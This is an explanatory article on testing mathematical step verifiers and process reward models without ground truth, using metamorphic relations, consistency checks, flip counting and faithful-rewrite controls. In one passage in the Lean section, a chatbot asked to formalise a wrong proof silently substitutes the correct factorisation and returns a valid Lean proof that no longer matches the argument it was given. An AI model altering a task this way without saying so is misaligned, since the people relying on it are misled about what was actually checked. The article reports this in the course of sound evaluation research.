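# Consistency and metamorphic checks on step verifiers without ground truth

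## What is a step verifier, and why can it not simply be scored on unsolved problems?

A step verifier is a model that gives a verdict or a score to each step of a written proof or solution. It has two main uses in mathematical AI. It can rank candidate solutions when a language model writes dozens of them for one problem. Its scores can also serve as the reward during reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, so that a language model learns to write steps the verifier accepts.

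Checking only the final answer takes much less work, but it misses flawed reasoning. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues point out in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) that language models often reach the right answer through bad arguments, such as testing a few small cases instead of giving a general argument, or citing a theorem that does not exist. Automatic answer checks also work only where a rule can settle the answer, which excludes most open-ended mathematics, according to *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025).

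The obvious way to evaluate a step verifier is to compare its verdicts with the step labels. A step label is the true status of a step, correct or incorrect, whether or not anyone knows it. Counting the incorrect steps that the verifier accepts (false accepts) and the correct steps that it rejects (false rejects) gives its error rates. This is routine for a textbook exercise. For an unsolved problem, someone would first have to work out the labels, which is the task the verifier was meant to do.

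### Notation and two specimen proofs

Let q be the question and s₁, …, sₖ the steps of a written answer. For each step sᵢ, the step verifier computes a score rᵢ, usually between 0 and 1, from only q and steps s₁ to sᵢ. Comparing rᵢ with a threshold, such as 0.5, gives a verdict of accept or reject.

Two small proofs will do as specimens. Proof A shows that the product of three consecutive integers is divisible by 6:

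1. One of the three factors is divisible by 3.
2. At least one of them is even.
3. 2 and 3 are coprime (they share no factor above 1), so the product is divisible by 6.

Proof B tries to show that the product of four consecutive integers is divisible by 24:

1. One of the four factors is a multiple of 4, so the product is divisible by 4.
2. By proof A, the product is divisible by 6.
3. Hence the product is divisible by 24.

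Proof A is valid. Proof B's claim is also true (1·2·3·4 = 24 and 2·3·4·5 = 120 = 5·24), but its third step is invalid. Because 4 and 6 share the factor 2, divisibility by both guarantees only divisibility by 12. The number 12 itself is divisible by 4 and 6 but not by 24. A sound proof would use the fact that two of the four integers are even and one of those two is a multiple of 4, so the product is divisible by 8. The product is also divisible by 3, and since 8 and 3 are coprime, it is divisible by 24.

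A good step verifier should therefore accept every step except the last step of proof B. That step is fairly easy to accept by mistake, since it ends in a true sentence and looks a lot like the last step of proof A.

### Trained scorers and prompted judges

A process reward model, or PRM, is a step verifier trained to output a numerical score for each step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic form as rᵢ = σ(f(q, s₁, …, sᵢ)), where q is the problem, s₁, …, sᵢ are the steps so far, f is a neural network, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the loss −yᵢ log rᵢ − (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ), where the label yᵢ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. The loss is near zero when the score is close to the label and grows without limit as the score approaches the opposite label. A generative PRM writes a critique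 of the step and then scores it, often by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the words "yes" and "no".

The other main kind of step verifier is a general language model prompted to judge a proof, an approach researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". It can mark each step or give the whole proof one grade, and users commonly sample several judgements and take the majority. A prompted judge needs step labels only for testing, whereas a PRM also needs them for training.

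A prompted judge's verdicts can depend heavily on its prompt, so "the verifier" in any such result means the model together with its instructions. Mahdavi and colleagues had one model grade the same 204 competition proofs with three different prompts, judging whole proofs rather than individual steps. With a general-purpose prompt, the model accepted nearly every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a stricter prompt written for proofs, 58% of the accepted proofs were correct, but the model rejected about one in eight correct proofs.

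### From step scores to a proof score

Ranking proofs requires one number per proof, so the k step scores must be combined. Four rules are common. The minimum takes the lowest rᵢ, on the view that a proof is only as good as its worst step. The mean averages the scores. The product r₁r₂⋯rₖ is the probability that the whole proof is correct, if each rᵢ is the probability that step i is correct given that all earlier steps are. The last-step rule uses only rₖ, which can be reasonable because rₖ depends on every step and the verifier can be trained so that rₖ scores the entire proof.

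The rules can disagree badly. The scores here are invented:

| Rule | Four steps scored 0.95, 0.95, 0.20, 0.95 | Twenty steps, each scored 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Mean | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Product | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The first proof has one step that the verifier thinks is probably wrong, while the second is long and has fairly good scores throughout. Taking the minimum step score separates them sharply. Taking the product puts them almost level, because multiplying twenty scores slightly below 1 gives a much lower number. For the same reason, splitting a step into smaller ones can change a proof's score. Using only the last step's score ranks the proof with the bad step higher. Scoring by steps may not help at all when the goal is a single grade, since Mahdavi and colleagues report that having a judge mark the steps separately and then aggregating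 the marks did not improve on judging the proof as a whole.

### What a verdict is about

"Step 3 is wrong" can mean at least three things, and a step has no definite label until someone says which.

It can mean that the claim in the step is false. On this reading, the last step of proof B is correct because the product is divisible by 24.

It can mean that the claim does not follow from what came before, and in that sense the same step is incorrect. In strict logic a theorem follows from any premises, even irrelevant ones, but a mathematician asks whether the stated grounds are enough to establish the conclusion. Here they are not, because 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24. A step can also follow from earlier claims and still be false. If a botched version of proof A began by stating that one of any three consecutive integers is divisible by 5, the step "so the product is divisible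 by 5" would follow, but it would be false, since 1·2·3 is 6.

It can also mean that the text does not justify the claim well enough. If the last step of proof A were shortened to "so the product is divisible by 6", without mentioning coprimality, the claim would still be true and would still follow. An olympiad marker might take off a point for the omission, but a number theorist would not notice it.

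Real grading schemes mix these. DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes and grades proofs, learned a three-level scale for whole proofs (Shao, Luo and colleagues, *DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025). A proof scores 1 if it is complete and clearly justifies every step, 0.5 if its overall logic is sound but it has minor errors or omits details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a critical gap. A score of 0.5 mostly reflects problems with justification, while a 0 mostly reflects problems with inference. Proof B would presumably score 0, even though its theorem is true.

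The mixing affects what a judge learns. When Mahdavi and colleagues trained a whole-proof judge on human verdicts, the share of its accepted proofs that human graders also accepted rose from 23% to 54%. On a separate set of problems with known final answers, the share of accepted solutions that had the right answer went from 60% to 63%, a change within the noise. Someone who looked only at the first result would have thought the training a plain success. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge got better at spotting proofs with missing justifications but no better at the mathematics, which would fit both results.

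### Where step labels come from

The most direct source of step labels is human marking. For PRM800K, an early and widely used dataset, people checked each step of model-written solutions by hand. Marking is expensive and imperfect even on problems with known solutions. On one large collection of proofs that Mahdavi and colleagues used, the human labels had an estimated accuracy of 90.4%, and a strong language model agreed with them 87.7% of the time, so the collection was of little use for distinguishing a strong grader from a very strong one. Shao and colleagues report that marking slows down as problems get harder and errors subtler. At research level, only a handful of people may be competent to mark a solution. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), on the company's attempts at ten research-level problems, acknowledges that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

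Sampling is an easier way to label steps. A language model completes the solution many times from the end of step i, and the fraction of completions that reach the correct final answer can serve as a soft label. If 14 of 16 do, the steps so far are probably sound. If the success rate drops sharply between step 4 and step 5, step 5 probably contains the error. However, a strong model can recover from a wrong step, which then gets a good label. The method doesn't work on unsolved problems because there is no known correct answer to compare against, and when the task is to prove a given statement, there is no final answer at all.

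A reference solution also helps by giving the grader something to compare the proof with. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) measured this benefit for graders of whole proofs on competition problems in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. Experts had scored 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7. The scores from OpenAI's o3 model differed from the experts' by 0.96 points on average when it had a reference solution and a marking scheme, and by 1.68 when it had neither. All six models in the comparison did worst with neither. Mahdavi and colleagues found less benefit from rubrics when graders had to accept or reject proofs, so the size of the effect is unsettled. This help is unavailable for an unsolved problem, which has no reference solution.

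The last source, formal proof, is the only one that does not require anyone to know the answer beforehand. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small trusted program checks every inference. But someone has to translate the written proof into Lean, and Ma and colleagues describe automatic translation as brittle. A failed translation is also weak evidence against the written step, which may be right but hard to formalise.

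A successful translation can also mislead. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) took the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x ≥ −1 and wrote a wrong proof of it, which factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to write this argument in Lean. It silently used the right factorisation and returned a valid Lean proof. As with proof B, the theorem is true but a step in the written proof is wrong, and the formal proof establishes the theorem without fixing that step. They also found mismatches in serious work. In OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, one estimate in OpenAI's paper uses four extra derivatives where the closest Lean version needs five. Bastounis and colleagues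 claim only that the Lean code does not show the paper to be right, not that the paper is wrong.

A verifier could also make its own labels. Shao and colleagues did this for whole proofs: they ran many independent gradings of each proof, used further model calls to confirm or dismiss every reported fault, and labelled the proof correct if no fault was confirmed. This replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training, and their quality checks found good agreement with experts. The method seems to work for producing training data, but it is circular as a test of the verifier on an open problem, because a fault that the model never sees will be missing from both the label and the verdict.

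People do test verifiers on solved problems and trust the result elsewhere. This is much better than nothing, but a good score can come from cues that have little to do with mathematics. For one test set of human-marked proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a toy rule that called a proof correct if its text contained a line of three dashes and the problem did not mention a triangle, and incorrect otherwise. The rule was right 65% of the time and beat GPT-4.1, a capable general model from 2025. It worked because the models that wrote the proofs were poor at geometry, and the ones that wrote the best proofs tended to separate sections with dashes. These patterns need not hold for a research manuscript.

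### Seven hundred manuscripts in a day

All of this matters more because proofs of open problems now arrive faster than people can read them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 preprints on 372 mathematical problems, produced by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. One of the preprints is 199 pages long.

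Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and, with it, a construction on which two others depended. OpenAI withdrew all three. It revised 14 more to fix faults in proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

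In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean proofs for about 42% of the results. They added that four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The other 58%, about 216 results, had no complete formal check. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to turn out correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and that his worry is the part without Lean proofs.

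This is also true outside OpenAI. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a system that made 3,800 automated attempts on open problems and whose output still needs human assessment. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarises an earlier project that used AI screening followed by expert review on 700 conjectures listed as open in a public database. The reviewers counted 13 as addressed, eight of them because a solution was already in the literature. When so few candidates succeed, experts see only those that pass the screening.

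Errors that readers happen to find do supply step labels, but these labels come late and only mark steps as incorrect. The withdrawals settled whether one sign was correct, but a lack of complaints about a lemma on page 140 of some other manuscript doesn't show that the lemma is correct, since perhaps nobody has read that page. Testing a step verifier on such a page now therefore requires a method that doesn't need the label, such as showing the verifier two related versions of the same step and checking whether both verdicts could be right.

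## What does a changed verdict prove, and what does an unchanged one prove?

Software testers met this difficulty, which they call the oracle problem, long before anyone used language models to check proofs. To test a program you normally need an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is right, but often there isn't one. For example, if a program returns a route as the shortest through a large road network, the only direct check is to compare it with every other possible route, and there are far too many.

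Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed running the program again on a related input and comparing the two outputs. Suppose all the roads are two-way and the program gives 34 km for the shortest route from x to y. The true length is the same in both directions, so if the program gives 31 km from y to x, the tester can tell that it has a fault without knowing the true length. A rule that states how the correct outputs for two or more related inputs must be related is called a metamorphic relation.

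Another of their examples shows that a program can be faulty even when its answer is right. The program had to solve three linear equations: x + 2y + 3z = 1, 2x + 2y + 3z = 1 and 3x + 3y + 3z = 1. It returned (0, 0, ⅓), which is correct, so substituting those values back into the equations finds no error. But when the second and third equations were swapped, which cannot affect the solution, the program reported that no solution existed.

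Passing such a test proves much less than failing it. A program that answered 34 km for every pair of towns would satisfy the reversal rule. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) note in *Metamorphic Testing*, a survey of the method's first twenty years, that metamorphic relations are necessary properties of a correct program, so even a complete set of them might not be equivalent to an oracle.

A pass is stronger evidence with some relations than with others. The survey cites a study of six programs in which three to six varied relations were enough, on average, to find at least 90% of the faults that an oracle would have found. It also describes two teams that tested compilers, which translate source code into machine code. One team deleted statements that a program never reaches on a given input, checked that the compiled program still behaved the same way on that input, and found over 100 faults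 in two popular C compilers. An earlier team used a different relation and found one fault in each of two compilers.

### Program verifiers that fail on a reordered program

The software tool most similar to a step verifier is a program verifier, which tries to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. In *Robustness Testing of Intermediate Verifiers*, Chen and Furia (2018) tested one called Boogie. They generated more than 87,000 equivalent variants of 135 programs through changes such as swapping independent declarations or merging two preconditions into one. One small program consisted of five declarations, whose order has no meaning in Boogie's language, but Boogie verified exactly half of the 120 possible orders. Chen and Furia could find no simple pattern in which orders passed.

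In the main experiment, Boogie verified 113 programs as originally written. Each had 100 variants, and for 13 of the programs (12%), Boogie failed to verify at least one variant.

If Boogie verifies one version of a program and fails on an equivalent one, the failure is the mistake. Boogie is designed to be sound, meaning that it reports success only when it has a proof, whereas a failure may just mean that it ran out of time or needed more hints. A language model that judges proof steps can wrongly accept as well as wrongly reject, so a conflict between two of its verdicts doesn't show which one is wrong.

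The technique is still used on systems that certify computations. *Arguzz* (2025) applies it to zero-knowledge virtual machines, which run a program and produce a cryptographic proof that they ran it correctly. Its testing tool merges two equivalent programs into one that compares their results as it runs, so the tester does not need to know either result in advance.

### The rule for models that people cannot check

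Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, extended the idea to machine-learning models whose answers humans cannot check. A consistency rule has two conditions, P and Q. Whenever P holds for the inputs x₁, …, xₙ, Q must hold for their unknown true answers y₁, …, yₙ. The tester finds inputs that satisfy P and checks whether the model's outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) satisfy Q. If they don't, at least one output is wrong, but the tester can't tell which from this check alone.

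A forecasting model that gives a team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give the same team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Someone who knows nothing about football can catch a violation of this rule.

For step verifiers, the simplest P is that two texts are versions of the same step, related by a label-preserving rewrite. Such a rewrite changes the proof but not the status of the step under test. Q is then that the two labels are equal. An invariance test applies a label-preserving rewrite and checks that the verdict stays the same. A flip is a difference in verdict between two versions with the same label, and a stable verdict is one that none of the rewrites tried changed.

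The last step of proof B infers divisibility by 24 from divisibility by 4 and by 6. If a tester replaces "Hence" with "It follows that", and the verifier rejects the original but accepts the new wording, one of those verdicts is wrong. The tester knows this without working out whether the step is valid. The conclusion depends on P holding, so after a heavier rewording someone has to check that the mathematics is unchanged. Q can also be a relation other than equality. For example, a claim and its negation cannot both be true, so the verifier should not accept both.

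### A test on a superhuman chess engine

Fluri and colleagues wanted to try the method on a model that clearly outperforms people, so they tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. It rates a position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win). No human can say whether 0.31 is the right rating for a complicated position, but the rules of chess guarantee that certain pairs of positions have the same correct rating.

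Fluri and colleagues used four checks. Rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference when there are no pawns and castling is impossible. Swapping White's and Black's set-ups makes no difference in any position. When a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the expected result. The same goes for playing the move the engine considers best, apart from small discrepancies.

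| Check | Positions | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing a forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

A gap of 0.5 is a quarter of the scale. The 0.09% in the first row comes to about 180 positions, and in each of them Leela must have been badly wrong about at least one orientation of the board. The test revealed these errors without anyone having to judge a chess position.

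A failure in the recommended-move check can come from the move as well as from the ratings. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate was 0%. The move was a blunder that let White force checkmate.

These percentages measure inconsistency and should not be read as error rates. Leela is almost perfectly consistent when the two sides swap places, but this may be due more to its design than to its chess skill. Leela always scores a position from the point of view of the player to move, so the swapped position probably looks nearly the same to its neural network. In the neural-network version of Stockfish, another superhuman engine, swapping the sides changed the rating by more than 0.05 in 25.0% of positions, while rotating or reflecting the board did so in only 7.5%. The two engines' scales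 are not directly comparable, but the order of difficulty is clearly reversed, so passing one check is little evidence of how a model will do on another.

More search made Leela stronger and more consistent, but it still failed some checks. Searching eight times as much per position cut its failure rate on the recommended-move check from 19.5% to 6.5% at the 0.05 threshold, and by a factor of between five and seven at 0.1 and 0.25.

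Fluri and colleagues also searched for failures deliberately. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the most promising positions, to find boards that Leela rated very differently after a half-turn. At a higher search setting than in the table, random sampling found gaps above 0.75 in 0.01% of positions, and the genetic algorithm found them in 0.09%. Two repeat runs gave 0.2% and 0.08%. Gaps above 0.05 fell from 15.0% to about 9%, because the algorithm selected for large gaps rather than frequent ones. Deliberate search is therefore useful for finding out whether bad failures exist, but not for estimating how often a user would meet one. A few hundred random rewrites without a flip are also fairly weak evidence, because bad cases may be rare enough for a random sample to miss easily.

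### How many errors does a flip reveal?

With accept-or-reject verdicts, the P and Q argument reduces to counting. Suppose the verifier accepts m of k versions of a step, all with the same label. If the step is correct, the k − m rejections are wrong, and if it is incorrect, the m acceptances are wrong. Either way, at least min(m, k − m) verdicts are wrong.

Suppose a verifier sees ten versions of the last step of proof B, which is invalid, and accepts nine of them. The split verdict proves only that the verifier made at least one error. It actually made nine, because only the rejection was correct.

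The nine-to-one split does not settle which verdict is right, because the ten verdicts are not independent. All ten versions end in the same true sentence about 24, and a model that misjudges the step because of that sentence in one wording will probably do so in most of the others. If the verdicts were independent and each had an 80% chance of being right, the split would favour the majority by 4⁸, or about 65,000 to 1.

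Suppose a verifier judges 200 steps in two versions each, and its verdict flips between versions for 24 of them. Each flipped pair contains exactly one wrong verdict, so at least 24 of the 400 verdicts are wrong. The other 176 pairs are stable, and a stable pair contains either no errors or two. The test results therefore fit an error rate of 6% (24 of 400), if all the stable pairs are right, just as well as one of 94% (24 + 352 = 376 of 400), if they are all wrong.

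If a fraction F of the pairs flip, the error rate over all verdicts lies between F/2 and 1 − F/2, because every flipped pair contains one right verdict and one wrong one. Flips therefore set a minimum error rate, but with no flips the error rate can be anything from 0 to 100%. The upper limit falls as flips become more common, reaching 50% for a verifier that flips on every pair, so a lower upper limit doesn't indicate a better verifier.

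No serious verifier gets nearly everything wrong, but the invariance test alone can't rule out a 94% error rate. Suppose experience on solved problems suggests that at most one stable pair in ten is wrong. Then the 400 verdicts contain at most about 59 errors, or 15%. The drop from 94% to 15% depends entirely on that assumption, which is reliable only to the extent that the solved problems resemble the open one.

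The floor also depends on how the tester reports it. Suppose a verifier has a 5% chance of rejecting each version of a correct step, independently. With two versions per step, 9.5% of steps will show a flip. With ten versions, about 40% will, although about 5% of the verifier's verdicts are wrong in both cases. A flip rate therefore means little without the number of versions. Similarly, at least one variant failed for 12% of the programs Boogie could verify, but on average only 3% of a program's variants failed.

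### Random sampling can look like sensitivity to wording

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompted judge can give different verdicts on two runs with the same text. If it accepts a text with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p), which is 18% at p = 0.9.

A tester who sees 24 verdict flips in 200 pairs of original and reworded text, a rate of 12%, could easily mistake random variation for an effect of rewording. A judge that accepted every text with probability 0.94, regardless of its wording, would produce about as many flips. Any claim that rewording changes verdicts therefore needs a control that runs the judge repeatedly on unchanged text.

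Fluri and colleagues ran such a control on forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo, a general language model, so their results are not evidence about step verifiers or proof graders. When they worded each question four different ways, the highest and lowest forecasts differed by more than 0.2 for about 30% of questions. When they repeated the same wording four times, this happened for 6%. Randomness thus accounted for roughly a fifth of the large discrepancies, even though they had set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero and taken the median of several runs for each forecast. Chen and Furia took a similar precaution with Boogie, counting a timeout only if it recurred in all ten repetitions.

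The control has to cover the rewritten text as well as the original. If the verifier accepts the original with probability p and the rewrite with probability q, one independent run on each will disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs on the same text disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) for the original and 2q(1 − q) for the rewrite. Subtracting the average of these two repeat rates leaves exactly (p − q)², which is the effect of the rewording. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the two versions disagree 42% of the time and the repeat rates are 18% and 48%, which average 33%, so the effect is 9 percentage points. A tester who repeated only the original would put it at 24 points. If p and q were swapped, the same tester would find fewer flips between versions than in the control and conclude that wording made no difference.

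The lower bound on error still holds, because if two runs on the same step disagree, one of the verdicts is wrong, whether the wording or chance caused the disagreement. The control is needed only to identify the cause.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs is a sensible way to reduce randomness, but it can make a wrong verdict look more reliable. If a single run accepts a step with probability p = 0.9, a majority vote of three independent runs accepts it 97% of the time. Two such votes disagree about 5% of the time, compared with 18% for two single runs. This is an improvement if the step is correct, but if it is incorrect, voting has made the verifier more consistent and also more likely to accept the error.

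### Numerical scores need a tolerance

A process reward model will almost never give two versions of a step exactly the same score, so the tester has to choose a tolerance and count only larger differences as failures.

When the true answer is a number, a gap between two scores proves a minimum error. If two chess positions share a true value y and the engine rates them a and b, then |a − y| + |b − y| is at least |a − b|, so at least one rating is off by half the gap or more. When Leela's two ratings differ by more than 0.5, at least one is therefore off by more than 0.25. A proof step, by contrast, is either correct or incorrect, and the score expresses confidence. If two versions of a correct step score 0.9 and 0.7, both verdicts are right at a 0.5 threshold, although the gap shows that something other than the mathematics affected the score.

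The tolerance can determine the result. On the rotated and reflected boards, Leela failed in 20.2% of positions at a tolerance of 0.05, 6.1% at 0.1, 0.6% at 0.25 and 0.09% at 0.5. Someone who picked the tolerance after seeing the data could report almost any of these rates. Fluri and colleagues counted gaps above 0.2 as serious in their language-model forecasts. They noted that the models favoured multiples of 5%, so rounding alone could produce gaps of up to 0.05. A sensible tolerance is at least as large as the rounding and the spread between repeated runs on the same text.

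Whether a change in score matters also depends on how the scores are used. If a threshold of 0.5 turns them into verdicts, a change from 0.52 to 0.48 flips the verdict, but a change from 0.95 to 0.55 does not, though it is ten times larger. If the scores are used to rank whole proofs, even changes well within the tolerance can matter. A rewrite that lowers every step's score from 0.92 to 0.90 would pass a tolerance of 0.05 at each step, but under the product rule it would lower the score of a twenty-step proof from 0.19 to 0.12, a drop of more than a third.

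## Do verdicts survive rephrasing and renaming, and was the rewrite faithful?

Renaming the variables in a proof or faithfully rephrasing it does not change the mathematics, so both can be used to test whether a verifier's verdicts stay the same. A program can rename variables by rule, but rephrasing usually requires a language model, which can mistakenly turn a correct step into an incorrect one or the reverse.

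Few published tests check whether step verifiers' verdicts survive rephrasing or renaming. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested rewording directly and found that rephrasing, lengthening or shortening steps barely changed the scores of two open process reward models. There seems to be no published test that renames the variables in a proof and checks whether a step verifier's verdicts change. Most of the evidence therefore comes from related systems, such as general language models that judge mathematical statements and models that translate proofs into Lean.

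### Renaming by rule

Proof A needs some symbols before anyone can rename them. Let n be the first of the three integers:

1. One of n, n + 1 and n + 2 is divisible by 3.
2. At least one of them is even, so n(n + 1)(n + 2) = 2k for some integer k.
3. 2 and 3 are coprime, so 6 divides n(n + 1)(n + 2).

Replacing n with m is safe if the program does it everywhere, including in the question. If it changed only step 3, that step would refer to an undefined m, and a verifier could fairly reject it.

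Replacing n with k breaks the proof, because step 2 would then claim that k(k + 1)(k + 2) = 2k for some integer k. This is true, since k = 0 works, but it doesn't show that the product is even for every starting integer, so step 3 no longer follows. Logicians call it variable capture when a new name clashes with one that the text already uses for something else. The usual fix is to pick a name that appears nowhere in the problem or the proof. Swapping two names also needs care, because changing every n to k and then every k to n leaves only n's.

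Renaming can change a step's meaning if it replaces a symbol that has a fixed meaning, such as the d in dx or e when it is the base of the natural logarithm. The same letter can also play different roles, as when i is the square root of −1 in one line and a summation index in the next. A subtler problem is that renaming can remove information a letter conveys by convention. Suppose a proof infers from "p divides ab" that p divides a or b, without stating that p is prime. After p is renamed to x, readers have no reason to assume that x is prime, and the inference fails for x = 6, a = 2 and b = 3.

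Rules can rename concepts too, such as by changing "even" to "divisible by 2". Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, wrote 60 rules for rewording theorem statements. Their program hides the formulas so that no rule can change them, and each rule has conditions for its use and a textbook reference showing that it preserves the meaning. These safeguards limit coverage. Only 14 of the rules applied anywhere in a set of 185 undergraduate theorems, and 37 in a set of 244 olympiad problems.

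### How a rephrasing changes the mathematics

The last step of proof B is invalid because it infers divisibility by 24 from divisibility by 4 and by 6. A language model asked to reword it might write "Since 8 and 3 both divide the product, so does 24," which corrects the error. A verifier that rejects the original and accepts the rewrite is right both times, but the invariance test records a flip.

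A rewrite can also turn a true statement into a false one. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) had GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, reword true theorems from Lean's mathematical library in up to eight ways each. They instructed it to preserve the exact logical content. One theorem was that if a number divides m and n, it divides m + n. GPT-4o's version was that a number divides a sum "exactly when it divides each" of the two terms, which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1.

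Of the 15 audited rewordings of logical connectives, 7 wrongly turned a one-way implication into a two-way one, which is the 47% in the headline result. With only 15 items, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly three quarters, and the two annotators agreed only moderately before they discussed their differences.

Other rewordings lost a condition. The square of |x| equals x² for real numbers but not for the imaginary number i, where the two sides are 1 and −1. The original theorem's setting excluded i, but the reworded version referred only to "a number". Claude, Anthropic's model, correctly answered that the reworded statement was false, citing i, but the test counted this answer as a failure.

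These rewriting errors caused roughly half of the apparent failures. Four general models wrongly rejected an average of 22% of the statements with reworded connectives, and removing the seven faulty rewrites cut this to about 11%.

### Rewrites that are correct by construction

One way to avoid such errors is to allow only changes that provably preserve the meaning. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, did this on a large scale, but tested final-answer checkers rather than step verifiers. These checkers are ordinary programs that compare a model's final answer with a reference answer, either to score a benchmark or to supply the reward in training.

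Some changes to a reference answer, such as adding a full stop after ½, cannot affect its value. If g is the reference answer and T is such a change, a checker that compares T(g) with g should accept. A rejection is a false reject, and nobody has to judge the case to establish that. Xin calls this a certified error. If T instead adds 1 to the answer, accepting T(g) is a certified false accept. Xin collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers, using 4,990 reference answers and 43 changes.

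| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Inputs that got a verdict | Failures due to spacing and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek's mathematics models | 95.2% | 100% | 50.3% |
| Cascade of text, numerical and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% | 17.5% |
| math-verify library, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 100% | 93.0% |
| math-verify library, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 100% | 74.1% |

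In math-verify's LaTeX setting, nearly all the failures came from things like a trailing full stop or a line break, whereas earlier reports had attributed rejected answers to the difficulty of reading LaTeX. The library's two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs. The acceptance rates are not strictly comparable across checkers, because Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of change it is claimed to handle.

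The worst false accepts came from the cascade. When an answer was off by one, the cascade always rejected it if the reference was below 10,000 and always accepted it if the reference was 10,000 or more. Its numerical comparison allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the reference was 10,000. This threshold isn't visible in the average false-accept rate on these answers, which was 16%.

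The cascade failed on equivalent answers only when it could not parse the input, and Xin counted these failures separately from rejections. Testers of step verifiers should do the same, since a prompted judge sometimes reaches its length limit before giving a verdict. Counting those cases as rejections would create flips unrelated to the rewrite.

Xin's construction establishes more about final answers than it could about proof steps. The reference answer counts as correct by definition, so if the verifier rejects an equivalent answer, that is a false reject. Renaming n to m in a proof guarantees only that both versions of a step have the same true label, so if the verifier's verdict changes, one of the two verdicts is wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

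*LGMT* (2026) describes tests of general reasoning models that rewrite premises using rules of logical equivalence. For example, "If x is S, then x is C or V" becomes "x is not S, or x is C, or x is V", and the model's judgement of the conclusion should stay the same. The rules guarantee equivalence only between the formulas. Turning the formulas back into readable English can change their meaning, as any rewording can.

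### Checking rewrites that a model wrote

Freer rephrasing has to be checked for changes in meaning. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, used an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another. They applied it in both directions between the original and the rewrite, and kept the rewrite only if the lower of the two probabilities exceeded a threshold. One direction is not enough because a text also entails weaker versions of itself. For example, "n is a prime greater than 2" entails "n is odd", but the reverse fails because 9 is odd and not prime. They also discarded rewrites that a language model found much less predictable than the original, since clumsy grammar can cause errors in the system under test.

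The systems tested classified film reviews, news articles and software issues, and human annotators judged that most of the rewrites passing the check had kept their label. One example replaces "superb" with "good" and gets an entailment score of 0.74. The review is still positive about the acting, but in mathematics an equally small change, from "at least" to "greater than", can make a step false.

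Two-way entailment also misses repairs if the tester applies it only to the claim. The invalid last step of proof B and its repaired version both conclude that 24 divides the product, so the two conclusions entail each other. The tester also has to check the grounds, and the entailment model has to detect that 4 and 6 have become 8 and 3.

Another option is to filter rewrites with several models. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) did this for a benchmark of small decision models, not step verifiers, that return probabilities for questions about short texts such as support tickets. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b proposed 1,697 rewrites, including translations and negations, then rejected 529 of them when asked to judge its own work. Claude reviewed the rest and rejected 345 more, bringing the total rejected to 874, or 52%. Claude's rejections are more worrying because they were 30% of the rewrites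 that gpt-oss-20b had passed. Some of the rejected rewrites may have been fine.

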